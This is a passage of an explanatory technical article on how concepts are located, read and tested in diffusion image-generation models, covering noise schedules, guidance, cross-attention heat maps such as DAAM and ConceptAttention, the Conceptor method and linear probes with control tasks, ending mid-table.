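# Explaining and discovering concepts in diffusion image-generation models

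## How image diffusion models work and what counts as a concept in them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes part of the noise in each of a series of passes, until a picture is left. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 use a written prompt to guide this process. The network learns what a dog or a watercolour looks like from training images and their captions. What it learns is encoded in its weights and in its activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute while making an image. Researchers who study concepts in diffusion models try to find out which properties that people recognise correspond to patterns in those numbers, where and when those patterns act, and whether they cause what appears in the picture.

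### Adding noise and removing it

Most image diffusion models descend from the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel gave in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training takes an image x_0, draws an array ε of Gaussian noise of the same shape, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The index t runs from 1 to T and sets the proportions of image and noise. ᾱ_t is the product of 1 − β_s over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at step s. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues use T = 1,000 and increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The image's weight in the mixture is then about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1,000.

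The network, ε_θ, receives the mixture and the value of t and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise draws and values of t:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

This loss has no term for dogs or watercolours. If the network learns to represent them, it does so because information about a picture's contents helps separate the picture from the noise.

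Generation runs the other way, from t = T down to zero. One denoising step computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z

where α_t = 1 − β_t, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. Because t counts down, the early steps, those close to pure noise, are the ones with the largest t.

Generating an image in a thousand steps is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes a later sampler called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which uses the same trained network but runs 10 to 50 times faster by skipping most of the steps. DDIM also lets the user set the fresh noise to zero. The prompt and starting array then determine the whole image, so a researcher can run the model twice with the same prompt and array, change one thing inside it for the second run, and attribute any difference in the image to that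 change.

At every step the mixing equation, solved for x_0, turns the noise prediction into a running estimate of the finished picture:

x̂_0 = [ x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] / √ᾱ_t

Ho and colleagues followed this estimate through generation and saw large-scale features appear first and details last. They also froze x_t partway through and completed the image from it several times. Faces completed from an early x_t shared only large-scale features, while those completed from a late one differed only in fine detail. Early estimates are blurred because a network that minimises squared error outputs something like an average over all the images that fit its noisy input. A blurred patch where a dog later appears may therefore only mean that several animals are still possible.

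### Latents, prompts and guidance

Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion process on compressed images rather than on pixels. It follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), in which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion process works only on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end to produce the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training image generators with limited data, a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position. That is 48 times fewer numbers than in the original image. Rombach and colleagues split the work this way because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people barely perceive. The autoencoder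 handles that detail and leaves content and composition to the denoising network, which is why nearly all the search for concepts happens in that network.

The prompt enters through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network carry these to the image:

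Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The queries Q come from the image activations, and the keys K and values V come from the token vectors. The dot product of an image position's query and a token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries d in each vector, scores how well the two match. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

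A prompt on its own often has too weak a hold on the image, and nearly every text-to-image system strengthens it with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without a condition by deleting the condition from a random share of the training examples. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

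ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

Here c is the condition (a class label in their experiments, the prompt in a text-to-image model) and w is the guidance strength. As w grows, individual images get better but vary less. Other papers write the formula as the unconditional prediction plus a scale times the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, as *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) does for SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. That scale equals 1 + w, so the same number gives different guidance strengths under the two conventions.

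Guidance changes the effect of activation edits because each step has two sets of activations. If an edit shifts both predictions by the same amount, the guided prediction shifts by that amount too. If it shifts only the prediction made with the prompt, the guided prediction shifts by 1 + w times as much. The same vector at the same nominal strength can therefore have an effect several times larger in one experiment than in another.

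### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and in SDXL is a U-Net. It shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again, while skip connections copy activations directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *SDXL* (2023) reports U-Net sizes of 860 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1, 865 million for version 2 and 2.6 billion for SDXL, whose text encoders add 817 million. A great deal of interpretability work has focused on the middle of the U-Net, the most compressed stage, though the skip connections let plenty of information bypass it. Every cross-attention layer uses the same text token vectors, which the U-Net doesn't change.

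Stable Diffusion 3 dropped this design. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) cut the latent into 2×2 patches, treated each patch as a token, and joined the image and text tokens into one sequence. Text and image keep separate weights but share a single attention operation, in which every token can attend to every other. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that both streams therefore change in every block. Halfway through the network, the vector at the position of the word "dog" already contains information from the image, so a method that relies on fixed token vectors has to be adapted before it can work on such a model. The prompt also affects the image through a single vector that summarises the whole text. This vector, combined with the timestep, adjusts the activations inside the blocks, so cutting the attention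 to "dog" may not remove all of the word's influence. *DiTailed* (2026) explains that in image-editing models, the input image's tokens join the sequence as well.

Esser and colleagues also changed the noise process to rectified flow, which joins image and noise by a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0 instead of the noise, and the running estimate of the clean image becomes z_t − t · v. They compared 61 training formulations by average rank, where lower is better. Plain rectified flow (5.67) ranked behind ordinary noise prediction (2.88), and the best result (1.54) went to a version of rectified flow that trained more often on the middle of the line. When studying concepts, the main mistake to avoid is assuming that "halfway through generation" means the same amount of noise in both kinds of model. At the midpoint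 of a rectified flow, image and noise have equal weights, whereas at t = 500 on Ho and colleagues' schedule the weights are 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise.

### Where to record a prompt

Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, a software toolkit for this kind of research, treat the text encoder, the U-Net, the latents and the decoder all as sites where one can record or intervene. For the prompt "a watercolour of a dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the sites come in this order:

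1. The text encoder turns the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers, filling the unused places with padding. Each of its layers has activations of its own.
2. The latent, 64×64×4, exists at every denoising step, first as pure noise. The decoder can turn the running clean estimate into a viewable picture at any of them.
3. Each block of the U-Net computes one activation per image position, on a grid that shrinks towards the middle and grows again.
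4. Each cross-attention head produces a table of weights, with 4,096 positions by 77 tokens where the grid is at full size, and an output vector for every position.
5. Each step ends in two noise predictions, with and without the prompt. Their difference is the prompt's pull on the image at that moment.
6. The decoder's layers have activations too, once the last step is over.

With guidance, fifty sampling steps take a hundred passes through the U-Net, two per step. A claim about where a concept is located must therefore specify the layer, the position or token, the step, and which of the two passes. Papers often use only the term "latent space", which can mean several different things. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review from Cardiff University, separates X-space (the noisy images of a pixel model), Z-space (the noisy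 latents) and H-space (the activations inside the network).

### Concepts, directions and superposition

In this field, a concept is a property of images that a person can recognise and usually name, such as an object ("dog"), a style ("watercolour"), an attribute ("red") or a layout ("object at top left"). Because this definition is based on what people recognise, researchers have to test whether a given model has anything that corresponds to a given concept. A model may well rely on regularities that nobody has a word for.

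The usual candidate for a concept's counterpart in the model is a concept direction, a vector d in activation space along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. The dot product of an activation h with d measures how strongly the concept is present. Replacing h with h + λd during generation, where λ sets the size and sign of the change, is meant to strengthen or weaken the concept, and is called steering. The direction that best measures a concept is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

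Concepts are easiest to work with when their directions are at right angles to one another, but a layer with n dimensions has room for only n such directions, and people can name far more visual properties than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present in any one image. If three concepts are represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, an activation that lies exactly along one vector has a dot product of 1 with it and −0.5 with each of the other two, even though those concepts are absent. In a real layer, the same overlap makes single coordinates respond to unrelated things, and pushing an activation towards "dog" disturbs other concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the overlapping concepts by rewriting an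 activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

All of this is post-hoc explanation, which is applied to a model after training. Ante-hoc methods instead build interpretability into the model before or during training. One example is a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts.

### Reading, changing and using

The claim that a model represents dogs in some layer can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

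The most modest claim about a concept in a diffusion model is that it can be read from the model's activations. A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, can distinguish images with dogs from images without them. But if most of the dogs in its training set stood on grass, it may have learned to detect grass instead. Even if the probe does detect dogs, later layers may not use that information.

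A stronger claim is that changing the activations changes the image. If a researcher adds the direction to the activations and a dog appears, then later layers respond to that direction. But the researcher chose the direction and its strength, and adding too much of it can move activations to values that no prompt would produce.

It is hardest to show that the model normally uses the representation, so that when it draws a dog for the prompt "a dog", it does so through these activations. Reading and steering can both succeed even when this is false. The test has to work on ordinary runs, for instance by removing what is already there and checking that the dog disappears while the rest of the picture stays, or by copying the activation at its natural strength from a run with a dog into a run without one. If the dog remains after the removal, the model may still use the representation, since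 the network may hold the concept in several places. Prakash and colleagues warn users of their toolkit that the features a method localises may not capture the causal structure of the model, and that steering or removing them can have side effects.

### Measures

Five measures recur in the evidence for such claims.

- IoU (intersection over union) is the area two regions share, such as a heat map for "dog" and the dog's true outline, divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 to 1.
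- CLIP similarity is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of an image and a text, or of two images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between two images in the activations of a vision network. Identical images score 0.
- DreamSim is also a distance between two images, tuned to people's judgements of which pictures look alike, and it gives more weight to content and layout than LPIPS does.
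- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two whole sets of images through the statistics of a classifier's activations. Lower means more alike.

None of these metrics is enough by itself to show that an edit succeeded. Prakash and colleagues used about a thousand prompts, with and without spectacles, to train a small intervention that adds spectacles to images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. For "photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged the result best when the intervention acted in the enlarging half of the U-Net. That version had the lowest CLIP similarity to the prompt, 0.246 against 0.321 with no intervention, and the largest LPIPS distance from the original image, 0.754 against 0.69 for the other two placements. Adding spectacles can lower CLIP similarity because the prompt doesn't mention them, but damage to the image lowers it too, so a low score could mean either. FID can also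 miss changes in individual attributes. Lakhani and colleagues cite work in which extra sampling steps improved FID while the frequencies of individual attributes drifted further from those in the training data.

### The studies and the models they examine

The Cardiff review gives the best count of the field, covering 81 studies. A search of five sources between 20 and 28 March 2025 retrieved 1,489 records, which yielded 64 of the studies, and following citations added the other 17. Latent-space analysis is the largest group with 35 studies, and 16 studies trace images back to prompts or training data. The review reports 65 post-hoc studies and 17 "intrinsic" ones, which is one more than the total. Its post-hoc subcategories add up to 64, so the 65 looks like an error. "Intrinsic" does not quite match ante-hoc, since the review classifies a concept-bottleneck generator as post-hoc.

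Thirty-five of the studies examined Stable Diffusion with its U-Net, and only four examined diffusion transformers. Newer work has begun to correct this imbalance, but slowly. In March 2026, support for FLUX-style models was still on DreamReader's list of future plans.

Some image generators are not diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* also covers Muse, which fills in masked image tokens, and Parti, which produces them one after another. The same history describes diffusion as a dominant choice, with transformers replacing U-Nets and the big laboratories sharing fewer details. The Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 families are known to be diffusion models because their developers have released the weights, but it is unclear whether some of the most heavily used services use diffusion. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week and describes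 the new model's speed, animation, editing controls and price, but leaves open whether it is a diffusion model. Outsiders can use it only through OpenAI's products and programming interface, so they cannot record its activations. Most of the evidence about concepts in diffusion models therefore comes from open models, many of them several years old, and how far it applies to closed ones is a guess.

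## What each prompt word contributes to an image

The words in a prompt name concepts, so they are a natural place to start looking for concepts in a text-to-image model. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", a researcher may want to know which part of the image the word "dog" affects, or what else the model associates with dogs. Heat maps made from the attention layers show roughly where a word affects the image. To find associations, researchers look for other words that together reproduce the model's images of a concept.

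### Heat maps from cross-attention

The best-known method for finding which parts of an image a prompt word influences in a U-Net model is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What the DAAM*. They ruled out the more familiar gradient and perturbation methods because computing gradients requires a backward pass for every pixel at every denoising step, and small changes to the input produced significantly different images. DAAM instead uses cross-attention weights, which are easier to get because the model already computes them.

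DAAM turns these weights into a map for one token as follows:

1. Generate an image and record, at every denoising step, the weight that each image position gives to the token. Each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own grid of weights.
2. Enlarge every grid to the size of the image, because the layers near the middle of the U-Net have coarser grids.
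3. Add up the enlarged grids over all heads, layers and steps.
4. For a yes-or-no mask, keep the pixels whose total is at least a fraction τ of the largest total in the map.

A small example has an image of four pixels and a single denoising step. One layer works at full size and has two heads, A and B. A coarser layer has one head and one position, which gives "dog" a weight of 0.3. Enlarging to full size copies that weight to all four pixels.

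| Pixel | Head A | Head B | Coarse layer | Total | In the mask at τ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | yes |
| Top right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | no |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | yes |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | no |

The largest total is 1.7, so the cut-off is 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68 and the mask covers the left half. If the dog really fills the left half and the bottom right pixel, the mask and the dog overlap on two of the three pixels they cover between them, an IoU of 0.67. At τ = 0.3 the cut-off drops to 0.51, the mask also includes the top right pixel, and the IoU falls to 2/4 = 0.5.

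The cut-off depends on the word's own maximum, so dividing every weight in the table by 100 would leave the mask unchanged. Even a word that gets almost no attention therefore gets a mask. *D-Fusion* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models to follow prompts better, reports that the map for "cat" has no clearly highlighted area when the prompt asks for a cat and none appears. A thresholded mask would still mark an area, so it would hide this sign that the model left the cat out.

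Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 100 more after swapping nouns between captions at random. Annotators outlined the objects by hand. With τ = 0.4, the mean IoU on the ordinary captions was 64.8% for nouns in COCO's 80 object categories and 60.7% for all nouns. A mask covering the whole image scored 20.4% and 21.1%. Mask2Former, a network trained on outlines of the 80 categories, did better on those categories (84.0%) but much worse on all nouns (32.5%). CLIPSeg, trained on outlines for free-form phrases, scored higher than DAAM on both measures. Swapping the nouns lowered DAAM's scores by only a few points, so the maps also work for combinations that the model has probably never seen.

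A word like "running" has no outline to draw, so to test other parts of speech, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps. Raters scored the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives around "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The test is lenient because, as Tang and colleagues concede, a map for "quickly" might pass just as well as one for "running".

When the maps for two words overlap heavily, the image is more likely to be missing one of the objects. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of the images when the nouns belonged to the same category and in 61% when they didn't, and the maps overlapped about twice as much for same-category nouns (a mean IoU of 46.7% against 22.9%). At most 36% of images had both objects when the overlap was 0.6 or more, compared with more than 70% when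 it was 0.4 or less. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) similarly reports that the maps look diffuse and fragmented early in generation if the final image will have missing or distorted objects. Both results are correlations, so they can help predict failures but don't explain them.

### Maps for diffusion transformers

In a U-Net the token vectors stay fixed, so you can make a map for a word that was never in the prompt. *BiasMap* (2025), which looks for social biases in Stable Diffusion, does this by matching the image's queries against the keys of any new word. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 update the token vectors from layer to layer, so a new word would have to join the sequence from the start, which would change the image.

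*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) got round this by adding tokens that take in information from the image without affecting it. The user lists a few one-token concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the model's text encoder turns each into a vector. In every block, the model also uses its prompt-token weights to compute queries, keys and values for the concept tokens. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens do not attend to them, so the final image is the same as it would be without them.

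Each attention layer then has an output vector for every image position (the rows of o_x) and for every concept (the rows of o_c), and the map compares the two:

map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

The softmax runs across the concepts at each position, and the final map averages the results over several layers.

An attention weight measures only how well one query matches one key. An output vector combines information from everything a position or concept attends to, so an image patch showing a dog and the concept "dog" should have similar outputs if they have gathered similar information. This is a plausible reason to compare outputs, but the evidence for doing so is mainly experimental. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with one main object each, comparing outputs gave a mean IoU of 71.04%, compared with 59.90% for attention weights and 29.68% for value vectors. The score for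 outputs fell to 61.96% when the concepts could not attend to one another. Helbling and colleagues suspect that this step makes the concepts more distinct from one another.

The table gives mean IoU (%) on these photographs and on PascalVOC, another collection with outlined objects. DINO is a vision network trained without labels, and TextSpan is a method for explaining CLIP's image network in words.

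| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1-schnell | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1-schnell | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 | not tested |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |

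These are real photographs. Helbling and colleagues encoded them as latents, added noise and passed them through the model. An intermediate amount of noise worked best. They also supplied the name of the object in each single-object photograph, along with fixed background words such as "grass" and "sky". The scores therefore measure how well the model's activations locate an object once someone has named it, which is easier than detecting whether it is there. DAAM's 64.56% here and its 64.8% in the earlier test come from different models, images and scoring rules, so the close match is a coincidence.

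### Text encoders mix the words first

The text encoder passes information between the token vectors before the image model receives them, but all these maps treat each vector as if it stood for its word alone.

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) makes the text encoder's intermediate layers visible by taking the token vectors from one layer, applying the encoder's final normalisation, and generating an image from the result. In Deep Floyd, an open model that uses the T5 text encoder, single objects became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only in the last few layers, up to layer 24. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. The image model was not trained on intermediate vectors,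 so a poor picture from layer 8 may mean that the information is missing, or only that it is in a form the image model can't use.

The same technique can locate the source of some errors. In about 80% of failures on simple prompts (a coloured object, or two objects in a relation), some earlier layer had a correct image. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. In both cases, the error starts in the text encoder, before any denoising.

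*Follow the Flow* (2025) examines tokens by generating an image from each token's vector alone. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican. In 11% of the cases studied, information crossed from one item in the prompt to another. For example, the vector for "pool" produces a pool table if the prompt also mentions a table, but still produces a swimming pool if the prompt mentions a chair instead. When the prompt mentions a table, a heat map for "pool" could therefore correctly highlight the table.

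Even the padding tokens after the prompt can hold content. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six models by replacing either the words' vectors or the padding's vectors with those of an empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, the padding had almost no effect on the image. FLUX's text encoder also put almost no information into the padding, but the padding gained information during denoising. Replacing FLUX's word tokens before every attention block and keeping only the padding produced images with a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 when both were replaced. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the cosy style came only from the padding, so a map for the token "cozy" would have missed it. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) finds that in models that edit a reference image, the padding also absorbs information from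 that image.

### Why a matching map does not show a cause

A heat map for "dog" that fits the dog in the picture perfectly doesn't show that the word put the dog there. ConceptAttention's concept tokens cannot affect the image, yet their maps fit objects better than maps made from FLUX's ordinary attention weights. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) even applies ConceptAttention to FLUX.1-schnell with an empty prompt.

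The picture can also influence the map. An image position's query depends on what is already there, so once a dog-like shape has formed, its positions will match the word "dog" whatever caused the shape. In "a dog in a kennel", the word "kennel" might have been enough to produce a dog. *D-Fusion* describes maps that locate objects poorly in the early steps, while the layout is still forming, and precisely in the middle ones. This would happen if the maps partly follow the picture, but also if a word gradually shapes the picture. DAAM sums the maps over all steps, which hides the order of events. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that compares them step by step.

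Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. If "dog" has a weight of 0.6 at some position and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution there has length 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, nearly seven times as much, though it looks fainter on the map. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026), which studies models that describe images, warns that attention weights can shift without much change in the output. ConceptAttention's maps account for the values, but *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that saliency methods of this kind all reduce many dimensions, heads and layers to one number per position.

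To test whether a word causes something in an image, a researcher has to change the word's influence and generate the image again from the same noise. Deleting the word is the simplest way, but it may rearrange the whole scene. For more control, Tang and colleagues fixed all the cross-attention weights at their values for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced only "rusty" with "wooden". The shed became wooden too. This agrees with the DAAM map for "rusty", which spread far beyond the shovel. It is still hard to tell which token carried the effect, because the text encoder may have mixed "wooden" into the vector for "shed". Tang and colleagues also showed only three such prompts. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) follows the effect of spatial relation words along the whole path from text to image, which takes considerably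 more work.

### Attention heads that favour one concept

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* that cross-attention heads are not interchangeable, although DAAM adds them up as if they were. Their study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 such heads, and 34 concepts such as colour, material and animals, each with ten example words.

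While the model generated 2,100 images, the researchers matched each head's image queries against one randomly chosen word per concept at each of 50 denoising steps. At each step, the concept with the highest average attention weight in a head received one point, for a total of 105,000 points per head. A concept's head relevance vector lists its points from each of the 128 heads, rescaled so that the average entry is 1. Each concept's pattern hardly changed between denoising steps.

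Each head's point goes to one of the 34 concepts even if none of them fits, so the counts alone are weak evidence. Park and colleagues therefore multiplied the attention weights of the prompt's words by −2 in one head after another. A copper object stopped looking like copper after 11 heads when they started with the heads most relevant to material, but only after 71 when they started with the least relevant. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads with the most relevant first and after 711 in the reverse order. Unlike heat maps, this test provides causal evidence. But multiplying by −2 reverses a head's contribution instead of removing it, so the test is better at showing that these heads can change the material than that they normally supply it.

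The vectors can also correct mistakes. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. To correct this, Park and colleagues rescaled the attention to that word in each head, using twice the vector for colour minus the vector for plants. Over ten ambiguous prompts with ten images each, people judged that the image showed the wrong meaning of the word in 63.0% of the original images and 15.9% of the corrected ones. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses these vectors to select heads for DAAM's heat maps.

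### Finding what the model associates with a word

A heat map for "painter" may show where the painter appears in the image, but it won't reveal that the model's representation of a painter draws heavily on Monet. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Conceptor, a method for finding such associations. It starts with 100 images that Stable Diffusion generates for a concept and looks for a weighted sum of other words that reproduces them.

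The candidates are the roughly 50,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary. Each has an embedding w_i, the vector that the encoder looks up before mixing begins. A small neural network f reads the embedding and assigns it a weight of zero or more, α_i = f(w_i). The weighted sum over the whole vocabulary is w*_N, and the sum over only the 50 tokens with the largest weights is

w* = α_1·w_1 + … + α_50·w_50

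This vector takes the place of a word in the prompt. Training minimises

L = L_rec + 0.001 · (1 − cos(w*, w*_N))

L_rec is the standard squared error in predicting the noise, measured on the concept's images. The other term is smallest when the sum of the 50 chosen tokens points in the same direction as the full sum, which keeps the explanation short. Because the weights are predicted from embeddings, tokens with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights. When Chefer and colleagues instead learned 50,000 separate weights, the CLIP similarity between original and reproduced images fell from 87.0 to 78.0 (out of 100) on a set of professions.

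"The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models" represents a concept as a weighted combination of tokens, then tests which of them matter for a single image. It removes one token at a time and regenerates the image from the same noise. If the CLIP similarity to the original stays above 95, the token is dropped, so only tokens that visibly change the image remain. For one picture of a snake, these were "twisted" and "gecko". In an image of a painter, removing "Monet" made the painting disappear, although the prompt didn't mention Monet. Reducing the weight of "stork" in an image of a construction crane changed the machine's structure, so the model seems to draw on both meanings of "crane", the bird and the machine.

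Across 188 concepts, Conceptor's reproduced images had a mean CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals, compared with 83.0 for the best alternative, which used principal components of the U-Net's activations. Conceptor's FID over the whole set was 9.8, compared with 18.2 for the next best method and 7.1 between two sets of the model's own images. When people chose the word list that best captured a concept's images, they picked Conceptor's in 70% of 160 responses. With three different training sets and starting points, 72–80% of the top ten tokens and 63–70% of the top 25 stayed the same.

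Some of the word lists exposed biases:

- "Secretary" included "womens", "girl" and "ladies".
- "Opera singer" included "obese" and "overweight".
- "Journalist" included "refugee" and "jews".
- "Pastor" included "Nigerian".

Chefer and colleagues note that such links need not be visible in the images. This makes Conceptor useful for finding biases that people would overlook, but also makes its findings harder to check. About a quarter of the top tokens change from one run to another, so a single surprising word may have appeared by chance. Tokens can also change meaning in combination. On its own, "link" produces the video game character, but in the list for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, avoid the fixed vocabulary by learning new tokens for the objects in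 an image and for attributes such as colour, but nobody can read these tokens as words.

Conceptor also replaces the word it is meant to explain with a weighted combination of other tokens. If 50 other tokens reproduce the model's images of secretaries, they capture much of what those images have in common, but the model may process the word "secretary" quite differently. Reducing the weights of "girl" and "ladies" makes the images generated from the combination less biased, but it doesn't change how the model responds to "secretary".

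## Reading concepts out of a model's activations

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's age, clothes or distance from the camera, but the model has to determine all three to generate the image. Heat maps for prompt words are little help in finding these properties because no word in the prompt stands for them. Researchers instead train probes on the model's activations to predict properties of the finished image. The simplest is a linear probe, which predicts one property chosen in advance. A recent alternative uses a language model, which can answer questions about almost anything in the image.

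### Training a linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation, the weights w and the number b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers keep probes this simple because a larger network might work out the property for itself from activations that contain only the raw material for it.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to study choices that the prompt leaves open. The procedure below mostly follows that paper, but the use of separate validation images comes from *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023).

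1. Write a prompt that leaves the property open, such as "a photo of a person", and generate many images from different noise.
2. Record the activations of each layer at each denoising step. For a property of the whole image, average them over all image positions. For a property with a location, such as depth, keep the positions separate.
3. Label the finished images with a classifier.
4. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
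5. Fit one probe for each layer and denoising step on the training images.
6. Pick the layer and denoising step that score best on the validation images, and report the score on the test images.

A network with 16 layers and 15 denoising steps needs 240 probes, one for each combination of layer and step. The best probe's score is partly due to luck, so the final score should come from new images. The probe also learns any mistakes the classifier makes.

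The prompt must not specify the property, because otherwise the probe may detect the prompt instead. Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to distinguish men generated with the prompt "a photo of a man" from men generated when the prompt mentioned only a person. The probes were right 62% of the time on unseen images, compared with 50% for guessing. For younger people, they were right 89% of the time.

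In Stable Diffusion 1.5, their probes worked better on activations taken just after self-attention, in which image positions draw information from one another, than after cross-attention. To test whether this difference affected the images, they steered the model by adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations to even out the numbers of men and women. The original model scored 0.564 on a measure where 0 is an even split. Steering after cross-attention lowered the score to 0.365, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks lowered it to 0.085. This fits their explanation that self-attention turns chance differences in the noise into one consistent person.

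Zhan and colleagues encoded real photographs as latents, added noise, and trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to compare two regions of a photograph, for example to decide which was further away. They measured AUC, the chance that a matching pair ranks above a non-matching one, which is 50% for guessing. Stable Diffusion reached 99.6% for depth, 95.4% for matching objects to shadows and 83.6% for telling whether two regions were of the same material. OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate images, reached 99.2% for depth, so that question was probably easy. The same layer in the enlarging half of the U-Net always worked best, but the best noise level ranged from t = 20 for material to t = 360 for deciding whether two regions lay on the same plane. These noise levels don't show when the model determines a property during generation, because a real photograph already contains the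 answer before the researchers add noise.

Some probes use small networks instead of a linear formula. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attaches them to the denoising network about 20% of the way through generation to predict the quality of the finished image. *Diffusion Probe* makes similar predictions from cross-attention maps, and these improve steadily between steps 1 and 15. Such probes are useful for stopping bad runs early, but an overall quality score is weak evidence of which concepts the model represents.

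### Controls

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If 80% of the images show men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. Hewitt and Liang proposed a less obvious comparison, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which deals with language models. The researcher assigns random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

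selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success may come from memorising. With images, the random labels must be assigned to something that recurs across images, such as the prompt. If every image had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new images, so any probe that did well on the real labels would appear selective.

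Other controls change what the probe or decoder receives:

| Control | What a high score would suggest |
| --- | --- |
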